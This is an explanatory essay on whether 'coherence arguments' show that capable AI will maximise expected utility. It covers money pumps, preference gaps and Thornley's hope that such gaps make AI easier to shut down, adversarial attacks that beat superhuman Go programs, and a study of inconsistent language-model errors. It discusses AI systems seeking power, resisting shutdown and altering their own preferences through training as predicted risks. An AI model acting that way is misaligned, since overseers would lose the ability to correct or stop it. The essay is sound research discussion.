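Many people who make the coherence argument expect capable AI systems to seek power and resist shutdown. Unlike Gustafsson's argument about rationality, the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will be like, so it depends on how often exploitation happens.

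### Departures other than cycles

Removing every cycle would not turn an agent into an expected utility maximiser. Suppose an agent scores each gamble by the largest sum it has at least an even chance of winning, and always picks the higher score. This rules out a preference cycle, but consider these two choices:

| First option | Second option | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | 60% chance of $100 | $40 and $100 | Second |
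| 60% chance of $40 | 36% chance of $100 | $40 and $0 | First |

The options in the bottom row are those in the top row with a 40% chance of getting nothing added to each. The independence axiom requires the preference to stay the same after this change, but here it reverses.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose the agent has a ticket that gives it the $100 gamble if a draw comes up, which happens 60% of the time. The trader charges $1 to exchange it for a ticket that pays $40 if the same draw comes up. If it does, the trader charges another $1 to exchange the $40 for the original gamble. The agent ends up $2 poorer than if it had kept its ticket when the draw comes up, and $1 poorer when it doesn't. This is a weak money pump, and an agent that looked ahead would decline the first exchange. The experiments on preference cycles don't show how often anyone loses money like this.

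Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An indifferent agent will take whichever option comes with an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a career in law and one in music might have no preference, and still have none if the law job paid a dollar more. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. An agent with one can't be an expected utility maximiser, because expected utility ranks all options on a single scale, where either one option is higher or the two are equal.

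*What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a discussion on LessWrong, follows a dispute that began with "There are no coherence theorems", a post in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from the four axioms and doesn't mention exploitation. Another, the Complete Class Theorem, concerns dominated choices but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

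To see how someone might exploit a gap in an agent's preferences, suppose the agent holds A and $10. It has no preference between A and B, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar.

| Offer | Result of accepting |
|---|---|
| 1. Swap A for B, free | B and $10 |
| 2. Swap B for A and pay $1 | A and $9 |

An agent that accepts both offers loses a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to accept either one. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has turned down A and $10 will refuse A and $9 and keep B.

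A cyclic agent that follows a history rule sometimes has to refuse a swap it would prefer. Thornley argues that an agent with preference gaps never has to, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the rule forbids Y because the agent turned down something better, X, and the only alternative is Z, which it likes less than Y. By transitivity, X is also better than Z, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

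Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object. This is true of an agent that accepts any swap it doesn't dislike, but an agent following Thornley's rule would object to the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful system that neither looks like an expected utility maximiser nor makes dominated choices. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked for a concrete example of a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. Both requests are fair because Thornley's rule shows that such an agent is possible, but not that anyone's training methods would produce one.

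The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the theorems need the missing assumptions but thought the omission harmless. He offered a small theorem showing that an agent's preferences contain no cycles if the agent puts a price on every possible swap and no series of swaps that ends where it began earns the other side a profit. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, since an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no definite price for some swaps.

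Another objection concerns chance. Suppose the agent that can't compare A with B faces one of two choices, depending on a coin:

| Coin | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A and $10 | B and $11 |
| Tails | B and $10 | A and $11 |

Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent chooses between A with $10 and B with $11, or between B with $10 and A with $11. The agent has no preference in either case, so it might take the $10 option whichever way the coin lands. It then has an even chance of A or B, with $10. The opposite choices would have given it the same chances with $11. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't regard A with $10 as worse than B with $11.

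Thornley answers that chance can also leave agents with complete preferences worse off than if they had chosen differently. That is true of bad luck, but here the agent could see before the toss that one plan was a dollar worse than another. It could avoid the loss by choosing a plan in advance and keeping to it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that an agent that stays consistent with its past choices would behave roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and followed it. If so, an agent with incomplete preferences might look more like an expected utility maximiser with each choice it made.

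Thornley cares about gaps in an agent's preferences because they might make AI systems easier to shut down. An agent that ranks every outcome will often have some preference about whether anyone presses its off switch, which gives it a reason to interfere. He hopes to train agents without such a preference, and argues that researchers overlooked this option partly because they believed the coherence argument.

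Bales also concludes that the argument fails, since an AI system could avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility. He thinks understanding why it fails still helps in deciding how to model advanced AI.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In one sense, every agent maximises expected utility. For the agent that pays $3 to go round its cycle and get C back, an observer could assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of the universe in which it makes exactly those trades, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises utility. Shah has used this point to argue that the coherence argument's conclusion can be true of any behaviour. Understood this way, the conclusion can't be used to predict whether an AI system will seek power, or even whether it will pay to go round a cycle again.

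The researcher Katja Grace responds in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can explain it that way. Coherence depends on how the behaviour fits the agent's internal preferences. If the agent made those trades because its preferences form a cycle, the observer's description doesn't change that.

One respondent in the LessWrong discussion avoids the problem by choosing a resource that people care about, such as money or energy, and asking whether the agent wastes it. This makes the prediction testable but weaker, because an agent might never waste money and still have incomplete preferences about everything else. The respondent also concedes that none of the classic theorems starts by assuming a powerful agent. They assume properties such as preferences without cycles, and someone has to show separately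 that powerful agents will have those properties.

### Which losses would create pressure

Nobody will bother to prevent exploitation unless it is costly, and preference cycles have rarely cost anyone much. The households that Echenique and colleagues studied could have lost about $77 in two years, but nobody took the money. Health insurance customers lost hundreds of dollars a year, and Anthropic's shop gave away its stock, but neither loss required a preference cycle.

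A developer who wanted to stop such losses would start with their actual causes. Anthropic made its AI shopkeeper check costs, which could help an agent with transitive preferences just as much. Pressure to prevent these losses should make AI systems well informed and hard to deceive, but it would remove preference cycles only if they interfered with that.

Narrow bracketing supports the coherence argument better than intransitive preferences do. Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants needlessly gave up 10p because they judged two gambles separately, and the researchers could design the choices to produce this loss without knowing anyone's individual preferences. To avoid such losses reliably, an agent has to consider its gambles together, which brings it closer to maximising expected utility over its total wealth. A trading system that handles thousands of bets a day would have a strong incentive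 to do this.

### Why AI might face more pressure than people do

According to AI Impacts, Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to coherence. An agent might reform its own preferences, the process that creates agents might favour coherent ones, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Each could happen much faster with AI than with people.

Developers can train an AI system on the results of its actions, so that it becomes less likely to repeat whatever loses money. A person buys only a few houses in a lifetime, but a model could practise buying them millions of times. How much this helps depends on how often the model is exploited during training. Suppose its profits vary by about $10 from one trading session to the next. If someone exploits it for $3 in one session out of ten, the average loss is 30 cents per session, which would begin to stand out from the noise after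 about 1,100 sessions. If this happens in only one session out of 10,000, it would take about a billion sessions.

Automated traders could make exploitation more common. A hundred goods form 4,950 pairs, and asking a model to choose between the goods in each pair would cost $49.50 at one cent a question. A person who took ten seconds over each question would need almost 14 hours and would probably expect to be paid. Once a trader knew the model's choices, it could check all 161,700 sets of three goods for cycles and use any it found against every copy of the model. The developer would therefore also have more reason to look for cycles first.

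A capable system might even remove cycles from its own preferences. When researchers pointed out a cycle in its preferences, GPT-4 replied that it would remove the cycle, and a future system with some control over its own training could act on such a decision. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that goal-directedness is self-reinforcing, because an agent with a goal wants to stay devoted to it and gather resources for it. Other participants asked for a proof, but nobody supplied one.

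These are good reasons to think the evidence from people understates the pressure on AI. Most people in the experiments met no exploiter, and those who did stopped losing money after a few rounds. If automated traders start looking for cycles in AI agents' preferences, the agents still operating a year later will probably have fewer cycles.

But the pressure wouldn't necessarily push an agent towards coherence. Grace asks why an incoherent agent should see its loss as a reason to reform when it preferred the result of every swap to what it had before. If an agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, it can justify almost any price for anything it would trade for apples, and it has no consistent standard for deciding which value to drop. People seem to become more coherent over time, but that doesn't explain why an AI system would. Training on profit avoids this problem because the developer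 supplies the standard. But it rewards the agent for keeping its money, which the agent could learn to do by refusing unsolicited offers.

### Coherence has a price

Making an agent coherent can also make its decisions worse. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between the two. One of his examples is a buyer comparing three cars:

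| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car has transitive preferences, but will buy a dangerous car to save $400. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000. This buyer picks A over B and B over C for safety, but picks C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. The better rule, which is the kind Tversky used to predict cycles, therefore produces intransitive preferences.

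Thorstad also describes a shopper who chooses a cereal carefully, then keeps buying it out of habit until something prompts them to reconsider. The shopper may switch brands one week even though neither cereal has changed since the week before. Someone who never reconsidered would be more consistent but would keep buying the cereal even after it became worse value. An AI agent that reuses old decisions to save computing power would face the same trade-off.

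He thinks this helps explain why complex minds often seem less coherent than simple ones. The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks, since even worms a millimetre long can have a reliable preference cycle. The tradeoff also shrinks as computing becomes cheaper. An AI system could easily avoid a cycle among three cars by calculating one overall score for each. It would have more trouble with decisions that involve thousands of considerations, most of which it has to leave out. A developer choosing between an agent that picked better cars and one that never cycled would presumably sell the first, unless someone was exploiting the cycle.

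### Go programs that remained beatable

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether training on outcomes removes exploitable flaws. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned largely by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It is designed to win as often as possible, so it roughly approximates an expected utility maximiser.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo. The most successful one won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring; it is unrelated to preference cycles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs can easily beat these opponents, because the opponents win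 only by getting KataGo to blunder. One of the original researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that arise in the attack | Never lost | Lost 92% of games to an attacker trained with 8% as much computing as the defence |
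| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely lost | Lost 81% of games to an attacker trained with under 5% as much |
| A different kind of neural network | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable |

The programs learned to avoid the particular trap they had trained against, but didn't learn more generally that an opponent can capture a ring of stones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and a human player would have handled them easily. Training against the attack made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more moves ahead, but an attacker still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions for each move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

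Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself has little chance to discover a weakness that its opponent shares. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, at least five other superhuman programs have the same weakness. This is a problem for the premise that capable agents remove harmful flaws, because training on outcomes tends to remove only the flaws that someone exploits during training.

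KataGo loses because it misjudges which stones are safe, not because its preferences are inconsistent, so the attacks don't show that capable AI will keep its preference cycles. They do show that an agent can pursue a single goal with superhuman skill and still lose repeatedly to the same trick, so maximising expected utility isn't enough to prevent exploitation. Finding a new trick was also hard. One attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor to win most of its games against a defended program, and it did so only when the program was searching relatively little.

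The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024. The 2025 work still uses the original attack as its example, but that is weak evidence about whether current versions of KataGo are harder to beat.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

If training did turn AI systems into expected utility maximisers, one might expect their failures to be consistent: a system with the wrong goal would pursue that goal every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the failures of language models are. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

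error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Here is how it works for a model that answers a question twice when the right answer is 10:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
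| 11 and 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 8 and 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The researchers adapted this measure to multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

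Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were somewhat less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

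Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They add that AI systems might still steadily pursue a badly chosen goal that developers trained them to pursue.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result about long attempts might instead come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. Variance can also make up a high share of a model's error even when the model makes very few errors. If the model in the middle row of the table improved and answered 10 and 12, its total error would fall from 13 to 2, but its error-incoherence would rise from 31% to 50%.

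The incoherence this study measures is almost the opposite of the kind that makes a money pump possible. If a model chose in the same circle every time, its choices would have no variance, so the study would count the cycle as bias. A model with one transitive ranking and a lot of noise would have high error-incoherence, but a trader couldn't rely on it to make the same swaps twice. The study is therefore better evidence about whether AI systems pursue any goal steadily than about whether their preferences are transitive. The researchers did this work in summer 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models.

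An exploiter can also take advantage of variable errors by repeating an offer until the agent accepts. An agent that accepts a bad trade one time in 20 has a 64% chance of accepting at least once in 20 offers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. If the trading agent considered each offer three times and went with the majority, it would accept a bad one only 0.7% of the time, and its risk over 20 offers would fall to about 14%. This wouldn't help an agent with a stable preference cycle, which would give the same answer all three times.

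### Close to maximising expected utility

Even if the coherence argument fails, capable AI might come close enough to maximising expected utility for the difference not to matter. Another example from the LessWrong discussion shows how avoiding dominated choices can lead an agent in that direction. Someone offers an agent a $1 bet on a coin, which returns $3 if it wins:

| Option | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
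|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | Gain $2 | Lose $1 |
| Bet on tails | Lose $1 | Gain $2 |
| Pass | $0 | $0 |
| Toss another coin to decide how to bet | Gain 50¢ on average | Gain 50¢ on average |

Neither bet dominates passing, since each could lose money. But passing never maximises expected winnings, because at least one of the bets is worth 50 cents or more on average, whatever the chance of heads. If the agent can choose between the bets by tossing another coin, passing is dominated, because the toss gives a better average result however the first coin lands. An agent that can randomise like this avoids dominated choices only by acting as if it had assigned probabilities to heads and tails and maximised its expected winnings.

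A participant in the discussion sketched a proof that this result also holds approximately. If no alternative would make the agent better off by more than some amount in every circumstance, then for some probabilities no alternative beats its choice by more than that amount on average. Passing falls short by 50 cents on both measures. An agent that could avoid only a one-cent loss by choosing differently is therefore within a cent of maximising expected utility in that decision.

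This result makes the coherence argument more plausible for an agent that already values outcomes on a fixed scale, such as a trading program whose only goal is profit. It doesn't show that an agent without such a scale will acquire one. Competition would probably make AI systems better at avoiding losses in the kinds of trade they make often, especially when someone is trying to exploit them. The Go results suggest that this improvement might not extend to tricks they haven't met. Competition would also put much less pressure on their preferences about things nobody trades.

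Thornley himself accepts that future AI systems might maximise expected utility for other reasons. He also warns that systems that don't maximise it can still be dangerous. An AI agent with intransitive preferences over three brands of coffee could still be extremely good at breaking into computers.
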